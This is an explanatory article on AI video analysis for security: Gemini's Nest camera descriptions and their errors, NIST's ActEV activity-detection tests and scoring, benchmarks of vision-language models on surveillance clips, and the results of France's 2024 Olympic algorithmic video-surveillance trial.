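The leaf blower case is consistent with two words having nearly equal probabilities, so that a small change in the picture can change which one Gemini picks. In the shotgun and yardwork cases, Gemini replaced what was there with something more usual for a garden. The knife case is less clear, because Gemini may have failed to recognize the knife or may have avoided the word. 9to5Google's reviewer noticed that the descriptions tended to be vague about objects the software seemed to have trouble identifying. Vague descriptions avoid false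 weapon alerts, but they also don't warn the owner about a real weapon.

Gemini's false reports of people in empty rooms bothered Whitwam more than its report of a deer in the family room. An alert such as "A person was seen in the family room" is alarming to someone who is out, and could lead them to call the police. Whitwam expected that after a few false alerts he would ignore even a correct one. Real intruders are so rare that most such alerts will probably be false, as with theft alerts. Google told Whitwam that subscribers couldn't turn off the AI description and keep the plain notification. The current help page has instructions for turning off Gemini's camera features on one camera or all of them.

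Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review* praised the camera and the app but called the AI "really bad at looking at your video footage". Whitwam was milder, judging that Gemini described most clips correctly but made mistakes every day. The two verdicts are compatible, since a camera that records dozens of events can describe most of them correctly and still make daily mistakes. Neither Whitwam nor 9to5Google gave a count of right and wrong descriptions, so their tests show what kinds of mistakes Gemini made but not its error rate.

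### People who were never there

Some users reported stranger errors in the same month. Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) collected their unverified posts from Reddit. In one man's summary, "Michael" had taken out the trash. The man had taken it out himself and said he had never entered that name. Another man, who lived alone, read that "Sarah" had taken out the bins and walked her dogs. The software also reported two dogs in his living room, but he owned only one. A third user read that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room. He did have a friend called David, but David hadn't visited and nobody had vacuumed.

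Nest cameras can name people through Familiar Faces, which compares a face with a library of faces the owner has named. It can give someone the wrong name, but only one from that library. If the reports about Michael and Sarah are accurate, the names probably came from the language model, as one Reddit commenter suggested. Stories about household chores usually have named characters, so a name is a likely next word for the model to generate.

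When the first man asked about Michael, the assistant replied that it could identify faces the owner hadn't named. This reply is weak evidence of how the system works, because the model generates answers about itself the same way it generates descriptions. The owner of the supposed Sarah account also got contradictory explanations when he questioned the assistant further.

Google replied that the features were in early access, and that it was "investing heavily in improving accurate identification" and using customers' corrections to improve the descriptions. It also said that all of Gemini for Home's features relied on Familiar Faces. Better face matching would help when a visitor is mistaken for David, but it wouldn't by itself stop a language model from making up a person named Michael.

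### Corrections and updates

Owners can rate each description with a thumbs up or down and explain any errors. After Whitwam explained that the animals were dogs, Gemini reported fewer deer, though it sometimes described a deer that was "probably" a dog. Instructions did not stop it from reporting people in empty rooms.

The correction helps because it supplies something the picture lacks. Anyone who knew the house would consider how often each animal is in the family room as well as what the blurred shape looked like:

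odds of a deer after seeing the clip = odds before seeing it × how many times better the picture fits a deer than a dog

If the shape fits a deer twice as well as a dog, but dogs cross this room 10,000 times as often as deer, the odds of a deer are 2 to 10,000, and the animal is almost certainly a dog. A model that classifies each clip without information about the household can use only how well the shape fits each animal, plus whatever it learned in training about animals and rooms in general.

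Google added this kind of knowledge to the product in June 2026 with Pet Memory. An owner gives a pet's name and species in Ask Home, and indoor cameras can then report that "Fido is walking in the kitchen". Google says this reduces misidentifications. A likely drawback is that the camera could also label a neighbour's dog in the kitchen as Fido.

Other updates address complaints from the first months. In December 2025 Google said the software had become better at telling cats from dogs at a distance, identifying animals' colours in poor light, and describing people whose faces weren't visible. It also added detail to descriptions of longer videos so that they would include the events owners cared about, which suggests that earlier descriptions had left some out.

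In June 2026, McNeal reported, the software began using clothing and other signals to identify people when it couldn't see a face. This should leave fewer family members unnamed, but the software might give a family member's name to a stranger in a similar coat. In November, Google announced more precise boundaries for the zones that owners draw in the picture, to reduce false alerts from passing cars and animals (Sharma, 2026, *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*). That change applies only to its newest wired cameras. A week later, Google extended clip feedback to homes with several administrators (Schenck, 2026, *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more*).

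The October 2025 tests are therefore a poor guide to how often Gemini makes mistakes now. It probably makes fewer, but Google's release notes describe these improvements without giving error rates before or after. Google also upgraded Gemini for Home to Gemini 3.1 in May 2026, but it announced the upgrade for the voice assistant and did not mention camera descriptions.

In November 2026 Google announced that Gemini's descriptions were coming to AT&T's home-security service, which includes professional monitoring by Abode (Chen, 2026, *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform*). If monitoring staff came to rely on the descriptions, a false report of a person in an empty room could have more serious consequences than worrying the owner.

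### Automations that start from a description

Since 27 May 2026, owners in early access have been able to use a written description of an event to start any Google Home routine. They type a description such as "Raccoon near trash bin", then choose which cameras should look for it and what actions should follow. Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026) gave the examples of floodlights that turn on for a raccoon and a notification that a car door is open.

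Google's own examples vary in difficulty. "Red BMW enters driveway" depends mainly on appearance, and Whitwam found Gemini very good at recognizing car models and logos. "Car door left open" is harder because a single frame can't show whether someone is about to close the door, so the software has to determine how long a door must stay open before it counts as left open. "Luke gets out of car" combines an activity with a person's identity, so it requires Familiar Faces.

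Google advises owners to describe only what the camera can clearly see and to use general words such as "person" or "someone" unless they are naming a familiar face. Using general words also keeps owners from asking the software to sort strangers by appearance, where biased descriptions would do the most harm.

When the system misreads a clip, it can trigger an automation before anyone has looked at the video. If it mistakes a couple of birds for a raccoon, an automation meant for raccoons will switch on the floodlights. That is only a nuisance, but mistakes with other actions can be more serious. When Google added security systems to its automations in January 2026, it let automations arm a system but not disarm one, so a misread clip could not have switched off the alarm at that point.

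## The ActEV tests: measuring how well software recognises activities

Ring and Google don't publish error rates for their searches and descriptions, but researchers have tested activity recognition on security-camera footage and published the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started one major series of tests, ActEV (Activities in Extended Video), in 2018. NIST developed it for a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme aimed to develop software that could send alerts in real time or find events in stored footage after an incident.

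The software receives long recordings and a list of activities. Each time a listed activity happens, the software must report when it starts and ends and give a confidence score. For long periods nothing on the list happens, and at other times several activities happen at once in different parts of the picture.

### The footage and the list of activities

The early tests used VIRAT, which has 29 hours of video from 17 camera views. Later ones used MEVA, a much larger collection that the software company Kitware made for the IARPA programme. The paper *MEVA* (Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues, 2020) describes three weeks of filming with about 100 actors at a training site run by the Indiana National Guard. The 38 cameras, some of them thermal, recorded more than 9,300 hours of video. Annotators marked every instance of 37 activities in 144 of those hours.

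| Kind of activity | Examples |
|---|---|
| One person | Sitting down, riding a bicycle, texting |
| People together | Talking, embracing |
| People and objects | Picking something up, handing it over, reading a document |
| People and vehicles | Opening a trunk, loading, getting out |
| Vehicles | Turning left, reversing, making a U-turn |
| Staged threats | Abandoning a package, stealing an object |

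When the film-makers gave each actor a detailed timetable, the actors concentrated on being in the right place at the right time and looked unnatural. Directing squads of five to eight people and letting each squad's leader assign the roles produced more natural behaviour. Some activities, such as opening doors, happened often enough without a script, but the film-makers had to stage the thefts and abandoned packages.

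Each activity also needed a precise start and end. Opening a trunk begins when the lid starts to move and ends when it stops. Loading a vehicle has a less obvious start, which Kitware's rules set at two seconds before the person extends the cargo towards the vehicle. Annotators had to mark only what the pixels showed. Corona and colleagues checked the annotations against confident "false alarms" from competing software and found that the annotators had missed fewer than 0.6% of activities in the clips reviewed.

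NIST has run some tests on public footage and others on hidden footage. *Summary of the 2019 Activity Detection in Extended Videos Prize* (2020) describes a competition that had an open round on VIRAT and a hidden round on MEVA. In the hidden tests, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. The developers never see the test footage, so they can't adjust their software to fit it.

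By 2021 the hidden MEVA footage totalled 144 hours, and NIST had added a test with "surprise" activities at sites unknown to the developers. The software was given a written description and at least one example clip of each surprise activity, then had up to 10 hours to train itself. A shop manager does something similar when typing in a new situation to detect, except that NIST had annotated footage to check the results.

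### How NIST scores the software

*ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan* (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2021) sets out the scoring method. A detection matches a real event if it has the right activity label and overlaps the event by at least one second. If the event is shorter than a second, the detection must cover at least half of it. Each detection can match only one event, so if two people abandon packages at the same moment and the software reports one abandoned package, the other counts as missed.

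The first measure is the probability of a miss:

P_miss = events missed / real events

This is 1 minus recall. The second measure is the time-based false alarm, roughly the share of time without the activity that the software wrongly covers with detections:

T_fa = (1 / N) × Σ max(0, S_i − R_i)

Here S_i is the number of detections covering frame i, R_i is the number of real events in that frame, and N is the number of frames in which the activity isn't happening. The sum runs over every frame. If two false detections cover the same second, that second counts twice.

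Both measures depend on the confidence cut-off, so the scoring program tries every cut-off and plots a curve of one against the other. The final score is the area under that curve, up to a false-alarm limit a, divided by a:

nAUDC = (1 / a) × ∫ P_miss(x) dx, for x from 0 to a

NIST usually set a at 0.2, so the score is the average probability of a miss as false-alarm time rises from 0 to 20%. Scores range from 0 for a perfect system to 1 for a useless one.

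Suppose a camera records for 1,100 seconds, during which five people load cars, one after another, for 20 seconds each. That leaves 1,000 seconds without loading. The software makes five detections, and each correct one starts and ends exactly when a real event does. The table lists the detections from most to least confident, with the running values of both measures.

| Confidence | What the software labelled as loading | P_miss | T_fa |
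|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The first loading | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Someone leaning on a car for 50 seconds | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | The second loading | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | Someone washing a car for 50 seconds | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | The third loading | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The software never finds the last two events, so its lowest miss probability, 0.4, also applies from 0.10 to 0.20. The score is

(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.55

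A 20% limit on false-alarm time is very generous, allowing 12 minutes of false alarms an hour for each activity. For its own programme, IARPA ranked systems by their misses at a 2% limit, or 72 seconds an hour. Even at that level, software looking for all 37 activities would produce about 44 minutes of false alarms per hour of video. Neither measure depends on how common an activity is, so buyers still have to work out precision from how often the activity occurs in front of their own cameras.

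### Why NIST changed the false-alarm measure

Developers could exploit time-based scoring by having their software report many very short detections, because one second of overlap was enough for a match. In principle, a program that ignored the video and reported a one-second detection every 10 seconds would match every separate event lasting at least 11 seconds, and its false alarms would cover only 10% of the remaining time. On a test with only such events, it would score 0.5.

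Real systems tuned to the time-based measure tended to split their detections into fragments, according to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023), a report on NIST's yearly video-search tests. Evaluators tried to review the top systems' output, but there was too much of it. NIST also had to limit systems in the hidden test to 280,000 detections per activity, which is still about one every two seconds over 144 hours of video.

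For its public test, NIST therefore went back in 2021 to a measure it had used in 2018, the number of false alarms per minute:

R_fa = false alarms / minutes of video

NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) ranks systems by their misses at 0.1 false alarms a minute. The program that ignores the video would produce nearly six false alarms a minute. The plan also tightens the matching rule by requiring the detection and the event to overlap for more than 20% of the total time they cover between them. A one-second detection inside a 20-second event overlaps for only 5% of that time, so it no longer counts as a match.

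The new measure is closer to the work of a person checking alerts, but the false-alarm rate it allows is still high for everyday use. At 0.1 false alarms a minute, one activity would produce six an hour, and the 20 activities in the 2024 test would produce 120 an hour from a single camera.

### The best scores, by year and by activity

*TRECVID 2019* (2020) and *TRECVID 2020* (2021) reported results on VIRAT. *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reported the hidden test on MEVA. All three used the time-based score with a limit of 20%, where lower is better.

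| Test | Footage | Activities | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, public | VIRAT | 18 | 0.484 |
| 2020, public | VIRAT | 35 | 0.423 |
| 2020, hidden | MEVA | 37 | 0.365 |

The scores improved, but the footage and activities also changed, so the table doesn't show how much better the software became. The 2020 scores also look worse under the stricter measure, in which NIST counted false alarms per minute. Carnegie Mellon University's system, the best on VIRAT that year, missed a much larger share of events under that measure.

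Ten teams entered the hidden test in 2020, with scores from 0.365 to 0.629. The University of Central Florida won with software that took about 41 minutes to process an hour of video. If the 2020 server was similar to the one in NIST's 2021 plan, which had four graphics processors, it could have run the winning software live on only one camera.

These scores come from software that is six or seven years old, and models and computers have improved greatly since. The differences in scores between activities will probably last longer, because they come largely from what a camera can capture. Godil and colleagues averaged the ten teams' scores for each activity.

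| Activity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Riding a bicycle | 0.252 |
| Vehicle making a U-turn | 0.263 |
| Making a purchase | 0.273 |
| Vehicle turning left | 0.368 |
| Vehicle turning right | 0.398 |
| Picking up an object | 0.519 |
| Handing over an object | 0.552 |
| Loading a vehicle | 0.655 |
| Stealing an object | 0.836 |
| Abandoning a package | about 0.84 |

The two staged threats were by far the hardest activities to detect, and they are the ones in the table that a security guard would most want to know about. NIST's later public test covered 20 activities but neither of these, so its scores don't show whether software has become better at detecting them.

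### Why a U-turn is easier to detect than a handover

A U-turn moves a large object, the car, across much of the picture in a way that few other events do. A handover may last a second or two, and the software has to recognise it from two pairs of hands and an object that may be no bigger than a phone.

Distance makes this worse. Corona and colleagues followed one actor through four camera views, in which she was 301, 176, 118 and 89 pixels tall. A hand is roughly a tenth as long as a person is tall, so hers would be about nine pixels long in the last view. On average, the boxes that annotators drew around people and objects covered less than 1% of a full high-definition picture.

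People and vehicles can also block the camera's view of an object. During a handover, the two people often face each other, so one person's back hides the object. When someone loads a car, the open trunk lid or the car itself can hide the cargo. Kitware's rules allow for this by ending the event when the person has visibly let go. The software has to recognise these events even when the object is hidden.

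Stealing an object involves the same movement as picking one up, and the difference is who owns it. Abandoning a package looks like putting one down until the person walks away and doesn't come back. The software's average scores were 0.519 for picking up an object and 0.489 for putting one down, far better than for stealing and abandoning.

Rare activities also give the software less to learn from. In the MEVA footage released for training, the number of examples per activity ranged from 5 to 750. But riding a bicycle was the easiest activity to detect, even though bicycles made up only 0.05% of the annotated objects. This is presumably because a person on a bicycle looks distinctive.

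The software recognised purchases surprisingly well for an activity that involves hands and small objects, possibly because people buy things in only a few places, such as the café that the film-makers set up in a foyer. The developers had training video from the same site, so their software could have learned to associate purchases with a particular counter. That association would help at the training site but be useless in a shop that wasn't in the training video. A test at an unknown site can expose this kind of weakness.

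### Clips in which something always happens

Many activity-recognition tests use short clips already cut to fit the activity. In one NIST test, each clip lasts at least four seconds and contains one activity from a known list, and the software only has to choose which. It can choose the wrong activity, but it can't raise a false alarm over an empty car park, because every clip contains an activity.

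On a continuous recording, software that picks the right activity in 95% of such clips must also determine, thousands of times a day, that nothing on the list is happening. The 95% figure doesn't measure how often it gets that right. Godil and colleagues noted that much research had also concentrated on social-media video and close-up views, in which the person fills much more of the frame than in security camera footage.

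UCF-Crime, which University of Central Florida researchers released in 2018, is closer to real surveillance than MEVA because its incidents are real. Its 1,900 security-camera videos total 128 hours and show ordinary scenes as well as 13 kinds of incident, including fights, burglaries and road accidents. The videos include enough footage around each incident that software has to find it.

But people kept and shared most of these recordings because something happened in them. Corona and colleagues pointed out that each incident appears from a single viewpoint, with little or no footage of the same place on an uneventful day. Without ordinary footage, a test can't show how often the software would mistake normal activity there for a crime. The software may also learn shortcuts, such as treating a grainy picture of a shop counter as a sign of robbery.

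The videos average about four minutes, and a camera recording continuously produces the equivalent of 360 four-minute clips a day. Software that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary clips would score fairly well on a test in which crimes were common, but it would raise 18 false alarms a day on one real camera, nearly all on days without a crime.

### Testing vision-language models on surveillance video

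In newer tests, vision-language models answer questions about a clip instead of picking from a list. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built *SurveillanceVQA-589K*, a set of 589,380 questions and answers about 159 hours of surveillance video from four collections, including MEVA and UCF-Crime. Some questions cover what happens, in what order and where. For clips with an abnormal event, others cover whether something abnormal is happening, what kind of event it is, its cause and its result.

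Liu and colleagues tested eight freely available models, the largest with 7 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). Another language model rated each answer against the reference answer, from 0 to 5, on four qualities, including factual accuracy and the order of events. The first column of scores below is the average across all questions, and the other columns cover only clips with abnormal events.

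| Model | All questions | Is it abnormal? | What kind? | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 3.02 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 1.52 | 1.81 |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 3.00 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| VideoLLaMA3 7B | 2.80 | 2.03 | 1.53 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| LLaVA-OV 0.5B | 2.76 | 2.94 | 2.47 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| VideoLLaMA3 2B | 2.69 | 1.87 | 2.03 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 2.68 | 2.32 | 2.56 | 1.96 | 1.65 |
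| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2.60 | 1.85 | 2.19 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| InternVL2.5 2B | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

No model reached 2 out of 5 on causes or results. The models also summarised abnormal clips less well than normal ones. Testers found the same difficulties with Nest's descriptions, which were mostly right about ordinary scenes but misidentified a shotgun as a garden tool.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, was the best at recognising that something abnormal was happening. But it may not have been better at telling abnormal clips from normal ones. Liu and colleagues asked the question only about abnormal clips, so a model that answered "yes" every time would never be wrong. The test therefore measured misses but not false alarms, which ActEV did count. Human annotators had also marked where each clip should start and end, so the models didn't have to find the events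 in a long recording.

The overall ranking is also questionable because LLaVA-Video 7B, which came first by a margin of 0.02, helped produce the reference answers. Liu and colleagues had it describe every clip. A language model then merged those descriptions with human captions, and another wrote the questions and answers from the result. LLaVA-Video 7B may therefore have gained points for describing things in the same way as the reference answers.

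About 88% of the abnormal clips came from UCF-Crime, and only 13 clips (0.4%) came from MEVA. The low scores on abnormal events therefore apply mainly to footage that people save because it shows a crime.

All eight models are very small by late-2026 standards, and the best current models would probably score much higher. Extra training on surveillance footage helped less than one might expect. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on their own question set, its overall score rose from 2.60 to 2.74, but its score for recognising that something abnormal was happening fell from 1.85 to 1.58.

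## The French Olympic trial: eight kinds of alert in real stations and streets

NIST scored activity recognition on recordings in which annotators had marked the events. In 2024 France tested similar software on live cameras in railway stations, metro corridors and streets, where staff had to look at each alert and decide whether to send someone. Parliament had authorised the trial in a law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games.

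The results come mainly from an official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament and specialists in data protection, technology and civil liberties, but also representatives of the police and transport companies that had used the software. These users supplied the counts of right and wrong alerts, each using its own rules.

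### What the law allowed

The four operators in the trial were the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes. They could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could cover the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, and each authorisation lasted at most a month.

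A decree of August 2023 set out a fixed label set of eight events, based on a national analysis of risks to the Games.

| Event | Who tested it | How well it worked, in the committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area | All four operators | Broadly satisfactory |
| Person or vehicle going the wrong way | Paris police, Cannes | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd too dense | All four operators | Broadly satisfactory |
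| Sudden crowd movement | All four operators | Uncertain, with very few cases |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, RATP, Cannes | Very uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes | Uneven |
| Outbreak of fire | Paris police, Cannes | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Paris police (during set-up only), Cannes | Very unsatisfactory |

Someone had to decide what counted as "too dense". One setting required more than 10 people, packed at more than five per square metre.

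The law banned face recognition, other biometric identification and any link to other files of personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. The law allowed detection only in real time, so police could not use the software to search old recordings for a suspect. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted these rules in May 2023. It added that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

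The government narrowed the trial further when it bought the software, excluding drones, which the law permitted, and products that keep learning from new footage. Wintics supplied the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, while Videtics supplied Cannes. The government had divided the contract partly by region to test several products, but Cannes was the only participant outside the Paris region, so most of the results concern Wintics's software.

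The first live use was at a Black Eyed Peas concert on 19 April 2024. By the end of December the operators had used the software at 33 events. At its largest, the trial covered about 70 places and 800 cameras. The state had committed about €886,000 to it by early January 2025.

Before an event, the operator and the supplier calibrated the software by drawing detection zones in each camera's picture and setting the thresholds. Each alert gave staff the name of the camera, the time and the type of event detected. The software did not draw a box around what had triggered the alert, so someone who received an "abandoned object" alert had to search the picture for the object. The RATP would have liked a box, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced by the software.

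### How many alerts were correct

The table gives the operators' counts during the Games and the precision (the share of alerts that are correct) calculated from them. For example, the RATP's intrusion alerts had a precision of 1,222 / (1,222 + 324), or 79%.

| Operator and period | Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
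| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 38% | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 359 | 42 | 90% | No separate figure |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong way | 21 | 0 | 100% | No separate figure |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 4 | 3 | 57% | No separate figure |
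| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% | No separate figure |

The Paris police produced no statistics for the Olympics themselves, on the grounds that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

The software performed fairly well on intrusion and crowd density. Most alerts for abandoned objects were false, which fits the ActEV results for abandoned packages. The task in Paris was harder in one respect, because a busy station is full of bags whose owners are a few steps away.

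SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but its other figures don't support this. The 989 included 102 correct alerts for objects and five for crowd density. SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events at which it used the software. Even if all 660 had come during the Olympics, the total would be 767 correct alerts, or 78%. Over the six events, 74% of intrusion alerts and 33% of abandoned-object alerts were correct.

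The trial had a much worse start in Cannes, where Videtics's software raised 37,194 alarms from 17 cameras in 13 days during the film festival of May 2024. That is about two a minute, day and night, for the one municipal police officer on each shift. Officers checked 25,639 of the alarms and never got to the other 11,555. None of those they checked required an officer at the scene.

The Cannes rate works out to roughly 0.12 alarms per camera per minute, close to the false-alarm rate that NIST's later public test allowed for a single activity. The city's staff called the system discouraging. They were more positive after three later events, for which Videtics raised the alert thresholds and the city chose its cameras more carefully.

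### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The committee distinguished two kinds of false positive. A technical false positive is a software error, such as reporting a puddle as an abandoned object. An operational false positive is an alert that is correct under the settings but of no interest to staff, such as an intrusion alert for a maintenance worker who is allowed on the tracks.

Some alerts are hard to put in either group. Suppose the software reports any suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute, and the owner is standing just outside the picture. The suitcase isn't abandoned, but the software has followed its rule, and an operator may still want to check.

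Precision in the table counts only technical errors. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. The other 21 were for things that SNCF considered worth checking, such as luggage, opaque rubbish bags or gas cylinders. So 38% of the object alerts were correct, but only 8% were for something worth checking. Better image recognition might prevent false alerts caused by puddles, but to ignore a cleaner's bucket, the software also has to account for which objects are normal in a station.

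The gap was far wider at the RATP. Its staff checked alerts in a separate room and passed on to the security control centre only those that seemed to need a response. During the Olympics they passed on 14 of 1,569 correct alerts, or about one in 112. The Paris police counted 55 of 431 detections as useful during the Paralympics, or about one in eight. The three operators' figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each operator defined "useful" differently. SNCF went by the kind of object detected, the RATP counted referrals to the control centre, and the police counted detections that led the command room to act.

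Interventions were rarer still. SNCF recorded seven in the whole trial, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. In one case, an operator received an alert and saw someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, and police later caught the person. The committee credited the software with one intervention by the Paris police. The RATP claimed 62 interventions, but the committee described these as cases referred to the control centre, only a few of which led to an intervention.

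These numbers are low partly because the Games brought exceptional numbers of police, soldiers, private guards and volunteers, who usually noticed trouble without software. At one stadium, the police had placed a camera at a side entrance where officers were already checking everyone who came in. SNCF avoided this problem by not using the software at the well-staffed stations near the Stade de France. It also didn't use the software at stations where nobody could have arrived in time to act on an alert.

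The best case for the software was Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris. Police used it to monitor a large closed area across the river that had no permanent patrols. When an alert came in, they could send a drone to look, then officers on bicycles. The RATP reported that it had halved its response time, measured from the alert.

### Why the software made mistakes

Perspective caused many of the false intrusion alerts. In a flat camera image, the head and chest of someone standing safely near the platform edge can overlap the track behind them, so the software reports a person on the track. Locating people by their feet, as Microsoft advised, helps prevent this, but crowds often hide people's feet. SNCF's software also had trouble finding the outline of a train, so it reported passengers getting on or off as intruders.

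SNCF attributed 94 of its 168 false alerts for abandoned objects to station furniture and 35 to puddles, reflections and lighting. The Gare du Nord had added furniture for the Games after the system was calibrated. The Paris operators had calibrated in good weather, but the Games opened in heavy rain. Some cameras produced so many errors that staff had to switch them off temporarily.

The software also sent security staff abandoned-object alerts about people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people. The committee considered this more serious than confusing a bag with a bench.

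The software also had difficulty linking bags to their owners. It could miss an owner who was sitting down, wearing the same colour as the floor or partly hidden by the luggage, and it then reported the bag as abandoned. It could not tell one person from another, so when an owner left and a stranger stood beside the bag, it treated the stranger as the owner and raised no alert.

The privacy rules partly explain this last error. SNCF and the RATP had taken part in a European project, Prevent, whose software searched for a bag's owner by clothing and general shape, without biometric data. The 2023 law did not allow such searches, and the two companies cancelled the tests planned for 2024. More accurate alerts for abandoned bags would probably require software that follows individuals through a station, which critics of the trial feared most.

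A high camera is safer from thieves and vandals, but people appear smaller and at a steeper angle. The Paris police found that their high cameras made it hard to count people in a tight crowd. Counts were also poor from cameras too close to show whole bodies.

The software made more kinds of error outdoors. At Vaires-sur-Marne, branches moving in the wind, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts. The fire detectors reacted to car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise. In Cannes, the software mistook a pavement for a person lying on the ground, and during a marathon its wrong-way detector worked in reverse until after the race. The software performed much worse at night, when most intrusions onto railway tracks happen.

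Many of these faults became less common with practice, mostly because of better zones and thresholds, since the software could not learn on site. Adjusting these settings takes time, and the law allowed live use only around events, many of which lasted a few days. London had tried similar software for longer, on live Underground cameras at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023, which gave staff a chance to adjust the settings through every season. The French trial covered many more places, so it is more informative about what happens when operators install the software somewhere new.

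### Gun detection in Cannes

Only Cannes tested gun detection. The interior ministry had made it optional for bidders, and Wintics had chosen not to offer it because it thought its software wasn't good enough.

At the film festival, the software raised many false gun alerts over ordinary movements, such as holding an arm straight or scratching a nose. It also missed some police officers' guns, especially those held against the body. Results improved at the Christmas market in December, helped by lower cameras and more careful calibration. The software detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol and toy guns from the fairground, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

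Officers went to check only one alert in all the Cannes tests. They found a blunt katana, a Japanese sword, that someone had won at a stall.

Even with a perfect gun detector, almost all correct alerts at such events would be operational false positives, because nearly everyone who carries a visible gun at a guarded festival is a police officer or a soldier. The detector would also miss any gun under a coat. Acting on a false gun alert can have worse consequences than acting on a false alert about a misplaced suitcase, as was later seen after a mistaken gun alert at a US school.

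### Why missed events remain unknown

The trial produced many figures on false alerts but almost none on missed events. To find missed events, someone has to watch the same video without the software's help and note everything that happens. The operators had hundreds of live cameras and few people to spare. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of the video, but only some operators did any, and only occasionally.

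SNCF compared its incident reports with the software's alerts and found no missed event of a kind the cameras were set to detect. This is weak evidence, because an incident that neither staff nor software noticed would not be in the reports. On 30 July 2024, serious crowding occurred at the Gare de Lyon, but none of the cameras set up for crowd density had the affected area in view. A station manager might consider this a miss, but the operators' method did not count it as one.

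The Paris police did no such checks on their own initiative. When members of the committee visited Vaires-sur-Marne, they saw that the software had detected two police patrols in the closed area and asked whether any others had passed through. The police checked and confirmed that there had been only two. The software had therefore detected both patrols, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

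The committee also wanted staff to stage events, for example by leaving a bag or walking into a closed zone. The RATP considered having employees simulate a crowd movement in a closed station, but decided against it because it wasn't sure the law allowed the test. It had also set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software raised no such alerts during the Olympics. The lack of alerts doesn't show whether the software missed dangerous movements or there were none.

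High thresholds also left few alerts for calculating precision. SNCF reported 100% precision for crowd density, based on five alerts. Software that is right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 tries (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

### A limited tool or a first step

The committee concluded that the software had a "limited but real" operational value, and that the trial had not infringed civil liberties in its design or use. It found no use outside the permitted events, places and types of alert. When operators were in doubt about the law, they held back. During the Games, for instance, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables three nights in a row. Before they knew the cause, the Paris police considered setting a line-crossing alert to find out when it was happening, but decided that the law probably didn't cover it. Staff identified the marten by watching the recordings instead.

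There were lapses in informing the public, though. The Paris prefect signed one authorisation the day before the opening ceremony but published it five days later, so anyone who wanted to challenge it in court lost those days. Many information posters were too small to notice. SNCF put up 150 posters, and only 32 people visited the web page they pointed to during the Olympics.

Most of the staff who used the software wanted to keep it, including five of SNCF's six video operators, but one Paris police officer told the committee it was "perhaps the future, not the present". In a survey of 1,005 people that the committee commissioned, 81% supported software that detects risky situations without identifying anyone. But 62% expected it to make general surveillance commonplace, and when asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and 18% chose AI video. Only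 one in five said they knew exactly what the trial was, so the 81% reflects support for the software as the questionnaire described it more than support for the trial itself.

Two associations objected to the trial as a whole. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns for digital rights, told committee members that the Games were a pretext for introducing a technology of negligible use, and that the government already planned to make it permanent. It expected face and emotion recognition to follow. It argued that a person's silhouette could count as biometric data, in which case the trial had been processing such data. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights association, made a similar argument about the way people walk. It added that the software could become a reason to put fewer staff on the ground, and that operators might start obeying alerts instead of looking for trouble themselves.

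The RATP's figures suggest that its staff did not follow alerts automatically, since they declined to pass on more than 99% of even the correct ones. But an operator who is busy dismissing alerts has less time to look at other cameras, and nobody measured that effect.

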